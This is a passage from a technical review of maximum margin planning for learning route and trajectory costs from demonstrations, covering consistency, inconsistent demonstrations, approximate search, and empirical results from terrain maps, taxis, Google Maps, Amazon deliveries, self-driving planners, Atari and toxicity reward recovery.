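Later work has explored other ways around the problem. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) replaces the single worst alternative with a weighted sum over pairs of outputs. The resulting objective is smooth, and the excess task loss is at most a constant times the objective's excess over its minimum, but one call to a route planner doesn't compute such a sum. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025) shows that another structured hinge is inconsistent for ordinary prediction but consistent when the predictor may abstain on parts of the output. Indifference between routes is a little like abstaining, but a robot still has to choose a route.

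A designer can also combine several people's labels for each example before training. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) shows that this can make an inconsistent method consistent, and applies the result to the structured hinge for matching problems. In the three-route population, suppose eleven people each draw a route and the designer keeps the most popular one, breaking ties at random. The first route is then kept 50.4 per cent of the time, just enough for max-margin training to favour it. With ten people, it is kept 49.8 per cent of the time, which is not enough.

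### Demonstrations that no weights can explain

Some demonstrations can't be optimal under any positive costs. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues describe an expert who stays farther from an obstacle than the planner would. If all the ground nearby has the same features, every cell has the same cost, so the shorter route always has a lower total cost. The learner can reduce the difference only by lowering the cost of the ground, so it keeps lowering it.

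One such demonstration can spoil the weights learned from a good one. Suppose we train on the original three-route map and a second map where the expert takes 11 cells of grass although a direct route has 10. The second map's hinge is the grass cost g plus a constant. On the first map, raising g by 1 and adjusting the road cost to match lowers the hinge by only 5/7, and only until g reaches 6. With negligible regularisation and no negative weights, the total is therefore lowest when the grass cost is 0 and the road cost is 3/7. The one unnecessary cell on the second map thus makes the planner take A instead of E on the first. Two copies of the first map would restore the right weights, but real training sets contain many unachievable examples. Ratliff and colleagues find that people's routes are often a few per cent longer than necessary.

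Their remedy is to normalise the counts of the demonstrated and planned paths before subtracting one from the other. If we divide by path length, the second map contributes 11/11 − 10/10 = 0, so it no longer lowers the cost of grass. They prove that the normalised update always has a positive inner product with the original, unless the two paths' counts are proportional. In their tests on overhead terrain data, normalising lowered the loss on held-out routes.

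Normalising also discards some useful information. When each cell has exactly one ground type, as in the example, each path's normalised totals sum to 1, so an update never changes the sum of the weights. Updates can still adjust the weight of grass relative to road, but not their overall level. The starting weights therefore need a sensible level, such as the cost of 1 per cell in the later, logarithmic version of the method.

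Smaller inconsistencies need a different remedy. An expert may pass a little too close to an obstacle on one map and keep well clear on another. Ratliff and colleagues replace the demonstrated path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around it, so that the learner doesn't have to fit every small deviation. They also suggest using several separate corridors when an expert considers different routes equally good. This makes the training objective non-convex, because the path being imitated depends on the current weights, but with more than a few examples they found all the local minima satisfactory. The corridor improved performance on held-out routes as long as it wasn't too wide.

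## How well has it reproduced people's routes?

Real maps and drivers rarely meet the conditions of these theorems exactly, so a designer also needs tests of how often learned costs reproduce routes outside the training data. The published tests range from a few terrain maps in 2006 to millions of trips on Google Maps.

### Terrain maps in 2006

Ratliff and colleagues first trained a planner to show two opposite behaviours using satellite imagery. They sorted the image's colours into five classes and used these as features, along with smoothed versions that recorded what was nearby. In one run, the only demonstrated path followed a road. In the other, it stayed among the trees, as a robot might if it had to stay hidden. When they planned in a separate region, the costs learned from the road path produced a route along the road, and those learned from the tree path produced a route through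 the trees.

One demonstration can therefore be enough when the preference is simple and the features capture it. But this was an easy test, because both regions came from the same image and a given colour probably meant the same kind of ground in both. The result is also only a pair of pictures, with no score.

The second test used laser scans from a helicopter. The features included the mean and spread of elevation, reflectance and colour in each cell, again with smoothed copies. On ground outside the training set, the planner's routes often matched the demonstrated ones closely. Where they differed, the planner still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

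Ratliff and colleagues compared these routes with those of two alternatives. One was the next-action classifier, whose routes were poor despite its accuracy on single steps. The other was a regression that learned to predict cost from the features, using regions that a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost. Its cost map looked plausible, but its routes were clearly worse, even though the trainer knew how the planner worked, could retrain after looking at the results, and had seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning had already learned. This is probably because a planner compares total costs over whole routes, so its choice depends on exactly how many medium-cost cells are worth one high-cost cell, which people find hard to judge by eye.

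A chart of loss on held-out routes by training iteration supports the same ranking. Maximum margin planning had a lower loss than the regression, and the classifier's loss was much larger than either. However, the paper doesn't give the number of held-out routes or results from repeated runs. The comparison also used the kind of loss that maximum margin planning trains on, whereas the alternatives were fitted to steps or labels.

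The pictures of held-out ground also include the loss-augmented path, which is usually worse because the augmented map puts the expert's route at a disadvantage. If the augmented planner still follows the demonstrated route, the learned costs favor that route by the full margin required in training. If only the final path follows it, the learned costs still give the right answer, but by less than that margin.

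### Taxi trips in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tested the method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers, recorded over 12 weeks on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. The 22 features covered road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn.

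Their own method gives every route a probability proportional to exp(−cost) and fits the weights to make the observed routes as probable as possible. It therefore predicts that drivers will fairly often take a slightly costlier route. The table compares its most likely routes with those of other methods.

| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route, per cent | Trips with at least 90 per cent shared, per cent |
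|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4 | 43.1 |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3 | 46.6 |
| Probabilities for each turn | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8 | 53.0 |

Maximum margin planning did better than choosing the fastest route, but worse than both probabilistic methods. Ziebart and colleagues argue that margin methods perform worse when the demonstrations are imperfect. They don't specify the loss field used in the comparison, so we can't tell whether a different one would have narrowed the gap.

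### Google Maps

In 2024, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reported a much larger test, on a graph with 200 million states, each a road segment. It used 110 million training routes and 10 million validation routes collected over two weeks. It compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila, Manchester and Orlando, with 360,000 validation trips. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the whole route exactly, which is a strict standard because the average driving route had about 100 segments.

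All the learned models started from a hand-tuned cost: predicted travel time plus penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The first, a linear model, adjusted the weights of road features. The second had a separate weight for every road segment, and the third added a neural network to those segment weights. The researchers used the version of the margin method from *Learning to Search* and scored the routes it planned without loss augmentation.

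| Training method | Cost model | Driving, per cent exact | Two-wheelers, per cent exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | travel time | 40.34 | 45.06 |
| None | hand-tuned | 42.74 | 44.75 |
| Margin | linear | 42.44 | 46.87 |
| Maximum entropy | linear | 45.21 | 49.14 |
| Margin | weight per segment | 48.53 | 52.33 |
| Maximum entropy | weight per segment | 49.22 | 54.01 |
| Margin | network plus segment weights | 46.82 | 52.20 |
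| Maximum entropy | network plus segment weights | 50.07 | 54.90 |
| Hybrid | network plus segment weights | **50.30** | **55.64** |

The hybrid uses probabilities for the first few steps away from the demonstrated route and then follows the lowest-cost path to the destination. It becomes the margin method if there are no probabilistic steps and the costs already include the margin, and it becomes maximum entropy if the number of probabilistic steps is unlimited. With ten steps, it had the best accuracy and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. But its lead over the next-best method was small (p = 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers), and its routes did not overlap significantly more with the drivers' routes.

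On driving data, the margin method with linear costs did slightly worse than the hand-tuned cost it started from. Exact matches fell by 0.3 percentage points, and overlap with the drivers' routes, measured as the segments in both routes divided by the segments in either, fell from 68.2 to 65.3 per cent. For two-wheelers, exact matches rose by 2.1 points but overlap fell from 71.5 to 70.5 per cent, so the remaining routes must on average have matched less well.

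### The cost model mattered more than the training method

Giving every segment its own weight raised the margin method's accuracy by 6.1 points for driving and 5.5 for two-wheelers. Switching to maximum entropy while keeping linear costs raised accuracy by only 2.8 and 2.3 points. The gap between the two training methods also depended on the cost model, so a single comparison can't establish how much accuracy is lost by choosing the margin method. For driving, the gap shrank to 0.7 points with segment weights but grew to about 3.3 when the neural network was added, because the network made maximum entropy more accurate and the margin method less accurate.

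Segment weights improve accuracy partly by correcting the map. In Nottingham, for example, the data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. With the hand-tuned cost, the planner sent drivers on a long detour. Training lowered that segment's cost until the planner used it. Such corrections are valuable for a navigation service, but unlike a feature weight, a segment weight can't help on a road without training data. The Google Maps models did worse outside the regions where they were trained.

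A weight also doesn't show why people use or avoid a road segment. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that matching observed paths is different from recovering preferences. In their example, a traveller who bypasses a toll road may dislike the toll, face a deadline, lack information or be avoiding congestion, or the GPS record may have a gap. A flexible cost model can represent all of these explanations with the same weight. They also find little evidence so far on whether models transfer between road networks.

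The Google Maps trips all come from people who were using the app's navigation. Many drivers were probably following a route the app had suggested, so some of the agreement may reflect the existing system as much as the drivers' own preferences.

### How Google set the margin

The appendix to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives the margin as a single number, which the researchers tuned by trying 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but not zero. They report one accuracy for each cost model, without a breakdown by margin.

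The margin method also used a fixed bias equal to the margin plus 0.001. The appendix doesn't explain this bias, but its size suggests a constant cost per segment that keeps every augmented cost positive, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires. If so, and if the margin m applies to each segment off the demonstrated route, an off-route segment would cost its learned amount plus 0.001 during training, because subtracting the margin cancels the rest of the bias. A demonstrated segment would cost its learned amount plus m + 0.001. The net effect would be to add the margin to demonstrated segments instead of subtracting it from the others.

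The bias's effect depends on whether it stays in place after training. If it does, each alternative's cost must exceed the demonstrated route's by m for every segment that isn't on the demonstrated route, but the bias also favours routes with few segments, however long those segments are. If the researchers removed the bias, the difference must be about m for every demonstrated segment the alternative misses. The appendix doesn't say which they did. Some of the margin method's shortfall could therefore come from this bias, which the other methods didn't have.

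### Delivery routes

The loss-augmented approach did better in a contest to predict the order in which drivers make their stops. Amazon released 6,112 routes by experienced drivers for training and 3,072 for testing, from five American metropolitan areas. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, grouped the stops into zones and learned a cost for travelling between each pair of zones. Their planner solves a travelling salesperson problem, finding the tour with the lowest total cost that visits every zone once.

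They used the full Hamming loss, which adds 1 to the cost of every link on the driver's tour and subtracts 1 from every other link. Negative costs aren't a problem here, because every tour of the same zones has the same number of links and can't keep looping.

Amazon scored each predicted route on how much its stop order and travel times differed from the driver's, so lower scores were better. A general version of the method scored 0.0535, which would have placed 11th among the 48 finalists. A tailored version scored 0.0302, which would have placed second. It added penalties based on patterns researchers had noticed in the data, such as drivers finishing one area before starting the next. It also changed the training algorithm, so the penalties may not account for the whole improvement.

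Neither score shows how much the loss contributed. The scale of the loss may well have mattered. The starting weights were distances between zones in degrees of latitude and longitude, far below 1, so the 1 added or subtracted was much larger than the learned part of the cost early in training. The researchers don't report results for a smaller loss. They chose not to train directly on Amazon's score, because that would have made the optimisation intractable.

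### Has anyone switched the loss off?

No published study seems to have trained a route planner with and without the task loss while keeping the features, data and training algorithm the same. Comparing the margin method with maximum entropy doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because maximum entropy also changes which alternative paths affect the weights. Its update has the same form as the margin method's, but uses a probability-weighted average over all paths instead of the single loss-augmented path.

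The three-route example shows how much this matters. With a road cost of 1 and a grass cost of 2, routes E, A and C cost 6, 7 and 8. The table shows each method's next update with a step size of 0.1 and no penalty on the weights.

| Method | Compares E with | Change in road cost | Change in grass cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, one-sided Hamming loss | C | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Margin, no loss | E itself | 0 | 0 |
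| Maximum entropy | 67% E, 24% A, 9% C | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Maximum entropy keeps learning without a loss because it still gives A and C some probability, and here it moves the weights in the opposite direction from the margin method. So we can't tell from its higher accuracy on real trips whether the margin method needs its loss.

*Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* reports an experiment that simulated deliveries to 200 customers by up to 15 vehicles, using real driving times as the true costs. Its loss-augmented method beat a cutting-plane method that had no margin and looked for the smallest change to the starting weights that would make the demonstrations optimal. But it also clearly beat an earlier algorithm that used the same loss and differed only in how it sampled the training examples. Because sampling alone made such a difference, we can't credit the win over the cutting-plane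 method to the loss.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison in the simulated decisions they used to test the augmented suboptimality loss. In their experiment with six yes-or-no choices and six continuous quantities, they compared versions with and without a distance term, and neither version penalised long weight vectors. The version with the term came closer to the true costs and made better decisions on new problems. The distance term was not the only difference, because the version without it had to make its weights sum to one to exclude the zero vector. The decisions were also not routes, and the simulated expert always chose optimally.

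For structured prediction more broadly, the most direct test of the margin is still the 2007 handwriting experiment, which compared a loss-scaled margin with a fixed margin and with none. A similar test on roads would be fairly simple to add to the Google Maps design. Its training starts from hand-tuned costs instead of zero, so its sweep could have included a margin of zero.

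## What happens when the exact planner is replaced?

During training, maximum margin planning needs the planner only to find the path that most violates its margin. Other searches can do this job, and researchers have used them for problems too hard to plan exactly. Suppose a search looks through a set S of candidates. It then computes

hinge_S = max over μ in S of [w·F(μ_E − μ) + l·μ]

If S leaves out some valid paths, this number can be lower than the true hinge. Finley and Joachims call such a search undergenerating. If S contains every valid path and some impossible ones, the number can be higher but never lower, and they call the search overgenerating.

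### Searches that miss the worst path

In the three-route example, suppose the search never finds route C. If the weights can't be negative and regularisation is negligible, training returns a road cost of 0 and a grass cost of 1.5. E then costs 1.5 and A costs 4.5. The difference equals the required margin of 3, so the computed hinge is zero. But C is all road, so its cost is 0 and an exact planner would choose it, for a task loss of 6. The true hinge at these weights is 7.5.

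The damage is smaller if the search has a known accuracy. Some fast planners guarantee a path that costs at most (1 + ε) times the minimum. If such a planner returns a path with augmented cost b, and all augmented costs are non-negative, the lowest augmented cost is at least b/(1 + ε). The true hinge can therefore exceed the computed one by at most

εb / (1 + ε)

At w = (3, 6), where all three routes have an augmented cost of 18, a tolerance of 10 per cent could leave a shortfall of up to 1.6 undetected.

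If the robot also drives with this planner, its path μ̂ costs at most (1 + ε) times as much as the demonstrated path. Repeating the earlier argument for the bound on the task loss gives

L(μ̂) ≤ hinge + ε w·Fμ_E

*Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable* (Finley and Joachims, 2008) proves bounds of both kinds for structured SVMs. At w = (3, 6), the second bound is 1.8 off-route cells. A has three and C has six, both above the bound, so the robot still takes E. Wide margins therefore also protect against an approximate planner's errors. At w = (1, 1.6), E is still the lowest-cost route, but A costs only about 4 per cent more, and the same planner might return A.

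These bounds don't guarantee that training will reach a low hinge. Kulesza and Pereira (2007) show in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* that learning can fail even when the approximate search has a rigorous accuracy guarantee. This can happen because the approximation makes good predictions impossible under any weights, even weights that would work with an exact search, or because its output changes with the weights in a way that misleads the learning algorithm.

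Finley and Joachims tested several searches on tasks in which each item can have several labels, such as a news article about both Iraq and oil. Every pair of labels had its own weight. This makes exact search intractable in general, but the tasks had only 6 to 14 labels, so a program could check every combination. Greedy search changed one label at a time. Loopy belief propagation, which can settle on a poor answer, passed messages between linked labels. The relaxation allowed labels to be half on. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels on test data when training and prediction used the same search. The last column is for a program that always predicts the same labels.

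| Data set | Greedy | Belief propagation | Relaxation | Exact | Same labels always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 10.7 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 18.1 |
| Yeast | 21.6 | 24.3 | 20.5 | 20.2 | 25.1 |
| Reuters | 5.3 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 15.8 |
| Mediamill | 23.4 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 25.4 |
| Synthetic 1 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Synthetic 2 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

On Reuters and the second synthetic set, training with belief propagation failed. Finley and Joachims attribute this to early stopping: the search did not find the worst violation, so the cutting-plane algorithm stopped as if there were none.

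Finley and Joachims also built a search that always returned slightly suboptimal labels, with about 90 per cent of the best possible score. It did much less harm. On the four real data sets, the test error changed by less than one percentage point, sometimes falling. On the first synthetic set, however, it rose from 6.9 to 13.2 per cent.

### Searches that include impossible answers

A relaxation keeps the most useful guarantee, that a low training objective means good predictions on the training data. This holds because the relaxation's hinge is at least as large as the true hinge, which is at least as large as the task loss. However, the weights must also score the correct answer above answers that could never occur, which may leave them worse than the weights from exact training. In the table, the relaxation did better than exact search on two data sets and worse on four, mostly by small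 amounts.

Training with a relaxation also made the model produce fewer half labels. On the yeast data, a model trained with exact search left 84 per cent of labels half on when it predicted with the relaxation, and its error was 45.9 per cent. A model trained with the relaxation left fewer than 1 per cent half on. Half labels always add some loss during training, so training favours weights that make the relaxation less likely to choose them. This is a good reason to train with the same relaxation used for prediction. Kulesza and Pereira also prove bounds on the errors of learning with linear-programming relaxations.

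For ordinary route planning, the linear programming relaxation is exact as long as there are no negative loops. The linear program allows a path to split, with half the flow going each way round a hill, but one of its best solutions is always a single whole path. The relaxation stops being exact for harder planning problems, such as finding the shortest tour through many places.

### Tours and factory plans

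The delivery-route method of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues has to solve a travelling salesperson problem for every training update. The Hamming loss changes a link's learned cost θ to θ + 2x̂ − 1, where x̂ is 1 if the link is on the driver's tour and 0 if it isn't. The augmented problem is therefore still a travelling salesperson problem, so the method can use any solver for that problem, including an approximate one.

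Approximation is less dangerous here than it was for the cutting-plane algorithm, because the subgradient method doesn't use the search to decide when to stop. If the solver's tour is within ε of the lowest augmented cost, its plane lies at most ε below the hinge at the current weights and never rises above the hinge anywhere. So

hinge(w′) ≥ hinge(w) − ε + q·(w′ − w), for every w′

This is the definition of a subgradient with an error of ε, and each update still points roughly the right way.

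Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared an exact solver with two approximate ones on Amazon's data. Lower scores are better. The times are for the largest depot, which had 1,133 training routes.

| Solver in training | Score, all data | Minutes | Score, 20% of data | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi (exact) | 0.0302 | 78 | 0.0334 | 16 |
| LKH-3 (approximate) | 0.0302 | 85 | 0.0335 | 18 |
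| OR-Tools (approximate) | 0.0306 | 70 | 0.0337 | 13 |

The approximate solvers barely changed the score, but they saved little time, and LKH-3 was slower than the exact solver. Each tour had only about 23 zones, and at that size a good approximate solver probably finds the best tour or one close to it. Problems with hundreds of stops would be a harder test. Using a fifth of the data saved far more time, and the resulting score of 0.0334 would still have placed second in the contest.

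The best model scored well even though it put about 32 per cent of zones in a different position from the driver's tour. The zones it mixed up were usually close together, and Amazon's score penalises such mistakes lightly.

Inexact search can also be safe for cutting planes if the stopping rule is chosen carefully. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) learned how planners at the chemical company Dow weigh competing goals. They had 70 plans, each covering 200 time periods, for a plant that makes eight products, and they trained on 50 of those plans. They used the suboptimality loss, which has no margin, and an integer-programming solver to look for better-scoring plans.

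The solver got little time in the early rounds. This is harmless because every feasible plan gives a valid requirement, even if it is not the worst violation. The solver needs to prove that its plan is optimal only in the final rounds, when training ends if it finds no violation, and belief propagation does not provide that proof.

The learned weights looked plausible. The cost of holding stock, the only goal with a directly known price, got a weight of zero, and a Dow planner confirmed that planners never calculate it. But of six hypotheses that Dixit and colleagues drew from the weights, the planner confirmed four and rejected two. One rejected hypothesis was that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start, but any preference would be the reverse. Weights that predict plans fairly well can therefore still be misleading about the planners' reasons.

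### A few sampled trajectories

A self-driving car has to plan its speed as well as its route, and it can't turn or brake arbitrarily fast. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021) note in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* that finding the best trajectory under such limits is NP-hard. Their planner samples trajectories that a car could physically drive, adds up the cost of each and picks the one with the lowest total.

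A neural network takes laser scans and a detailed map and computes a cost for every location at each moment of the next three seconds. Because the network replaces the weighted sum of features, the training objective is no longer convex in the learned parameters.

For each human trajectory, training samples N alternatives. Let ĉ_t be the cost of the human's position at time t and c_{i,t} the cost of alternative i's position. The loss is

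max over i of Σ_t [ĉ_t − c_{i,t} + d_{i,t} + γ_{i,t}]₊

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The task loss has two parts: d is the distance from the human's position, and γ is a constant that applies whenever the alternative breaks a traffic rule, for example by hitting another vehicle or running a red light.

Setting negative values to zero at each time step makes this loss stricter than a hinge over the whole path. Suppose the human's trajectory costs 3 and then 1, an alternative costs 1 and then 6, and the task loss is 1 at each step. The alternative costs 3 more in total, which exceeds the required margin of 2, so the ordinary hinge is zero. Zeng and colleagues' loss is 3, because the human's position costs 2 more at the first step and the task loss adds 1. They chose this form to stop a single moment from dominating the loss. The drawback is that a much lower cost later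 in a manoeuvre can't offset a slightly higher cost at the start.

The search maximizes over only the sampled trajectories, so it can miss the worst trajectory, as undergenerating searches do. If the cheapest sampled trajectory costs no more than the human's, the training loss still limits its distance from the human's trajectory and its rule violations. But on the road the car draws new samples, which may include neither the human's trajectory nor any that training ruled out.

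Zeng and colleagues trained on 5,000 driving scenarios from several North American cities and tested on 1,000. The table compares their planner with the same planner trained without γ, a planner that used hand-set costs, and a network that learned to predict the human's positions directly.

| Planner | Plans that collide within 3 s, per cent | Distance from human after 3 s, metres |
|---|---|---|
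| Margin loss with γ | **0.78** | 2.35 |
| Margin loss without γ | 1.40 | not given |
| Hand-set costs | 2.21 | 2.99 |
| Direct prediction | 1.72 | **1.92** |

Direct prediction stayed closest to the human but collided more than twice as often as the full planner. A car can be close to the human's position and still overlap the vehicle in front.

Dropping γ changed only the task loss, and it raised the collision rate by about 80 per cent. The network detected other vehicles just as accurately as before. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of task loss matters to a planner. The distance term remained, so the result doesn't show what happens with no task loss at all. Part of γ's benefit may also come from new information rather than a wider margin, because γ identifies which alternatives would have led to a crash, and the human drivers in the data seldom crash.

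Some later driving planners kept the margin and others dropped it. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020), which plans from camera images alone, dropped it. It chooses from a fixed list of template trajectories and trains with the maximum entropy method over that list instead of all paths. This needs no task loss, but it treats a template that ends in a crash the same as any other template the human didn't choose.

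*QuAD* (2024) returned to max-margin training. It first trains a network to predict which parts of the road other objects will occupy, then freezes that network and learns a small set of weights for combining the costs. The margin for each alternative trajectory depends on how far it is from the human's and whether it hits anything. This is close to the original 2006 method, with learned predictions as the features.

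### A choice among single actions

Sampling reduces the number of trajectories to compare. Comparing one action at a time leaves even fewer alternatives, because most planning problems offer only a few actions in each state. In 2012, Klein, Geist and colleagues showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* how to learn a reward this way without planning.

Let Φ(s, a) be the expected feature totals if the robot takes action a in state s and then does what the expert would do. The resulting cost is K(s, a) = w·Φ(s, a). The learner requires the expert's action a_E to be cheaper than every other action by a margin:

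K(s, a_E) ≤ K(s, a) − l(a_E, a) + ξ, for every action a

This is an ordinary multiclass classification problem with actions as the classes. Φ depends on the expert and the map but not on the weights, so a program can estimate it once, before training. Klein and colleagues prove that the expert's policy is nearly optimal under the learned reward, and they demonstrate the method on a driving simulator.

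The difficulty is estimating Φ for actions that the expert never took. This requires knowing what the expert would have done after a wrong turn, which the demonstrations don't show. Klein and colleagues use a heuristic for these actions when they have only the expert's own trajectories.

Action margins can still add up to a margin for a whole path. Suppose every wrong action in every state costs at least 1 more than the expert's action there, and let V(s) be the expert's cost from s to the goal. If moves always succeed, K(s, a) is the cost of the step plus V of the next state. Along any path to the goal, the V terms cancel except at the start, which leaves

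cost of the path = V(start) + Σ [K(s, a) − V(s)] ≥ V(start) + k

where k is the number of steps at which the path departs from the expert's choice. This works only if the margins hold in every state the path visits, including those far from any demonstration.

The count k can also be much smaller than the number of off-route cells. In the three-route example, A and C each leave E at the first step. If there are no further choices after that, each departs only once, so the required margin is 1 for both instead of 3 and 6. The learned weights are then the same as with the constant margin, which changed the robot's choice on the new map. An action margin is the same for a short detour and a long one unless the designer builds the difference into l.

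Reinforcement learning has used the same margin for a different purpose. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained networks to play Atari games from the score and a few human games. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after an action, which is a cost with its sign reversed. One of their four training terms is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

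where l is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for the other 17. The program can check all 18 actions directly, so it needs no search. The game already provides the reward here, so the margin teaches the network to value the human's actions and doesn't recover a hidden objective.

Hester and colleagues point out that this term alone does not constrain how the values of consecutive states relate. Klein and colleagues' K(s, a) automatically equals the cost of a step plus the cost from the next state, which is why the sum above cancels. A network that outputs Q directly does not guarantee this relation, so Hester and colleagues add two temporal-difference terms, which pull each value towards the reward received plus the estimated value of a later state.

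The temporal-difference terms need the margin as well. Human games cover few of the possible actions, so the network's values for untried actions are initially arbitrary. A temporal-difference update uses the highest value in the next state, which may well be one of these arbitrary values, and spreads it to earlier states. The margin keeps the values of untried actions below the value of the human's action.

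Given 3 to 12 human demonstrations per game, the method scored higher in its first million steps than a similar learner without demonstrations on 41 of 42 games. It eventually beat the best human demonstration on 14. When Hester and colleagues removed the margin term, learning started from a much lower score and improved more slowly. Removing the longer-range temporal-difference term hurt almost as much, and replacing the margin with the usual classification loss also lowered performance. These comparisons cover only two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, but they suggest that both terms contribute.

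### One alternative per text

A language model's answer is a long sequence of words, but a learner can treat the whole answer as a single action. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used this simplification in *Learning from Failures*. They trained small language models to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to infer that reward from the models' outputs.

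For each of 20,000 prompts, they paired an answer o⁺ from the trained model with an answer o⁻ from the original one. The trained model's answer should cost less by a constant margin M = 0.8, so the loss for a pair is

max(0, M − [cost(o⁻) − cost(o⁺)])

Training compares each answer with one sampled alternative instead of searching for the worst violator, so the hinge loss can be far below its value over all possible texts. There is also no task loss, so an answer has to beat a mildly rude alternative by the same margin as a threat.

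They compared this with a maximum entropy version and with their own "failure-aware" variants, which add a correction for difficult pairs and require a larger margin or a sharper distinction on them. Some variants used toxicity labels to identify these pairs, and others chose those with the smallest cost differences. In the table, F1 measures how well the learned scores identify toxic text. The last column is the distance between the learned and true rewards after removing differences in scale and offset, so lower is better.

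| Method | F1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | **0.628** |
| Margin, failures from small differences | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from small differences | **0.802** | 0.822 |

The plain margin method classified slightly worse than maximum entropy but came slightly closer to the true reward, so its disadvantage on road networks doesn't clearly carry over to text. The recovered rewards were also good enough for training. Models trained on a failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a standard recovered reward and 4 per cent for the true one.

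In Patel and colleagues' table, the variant without labels recovered the reward least faithfully, although their text says it did so most faithfully. Both versions that relied on small differences classified better than the others but ended up furthest from the true reward. One possible explanation is that these versions most strongly separate pairs with similar scores, and some of those texts may be about equally toxic. A margin proportional to the difference in toxicity would require the least separation for such pairs.
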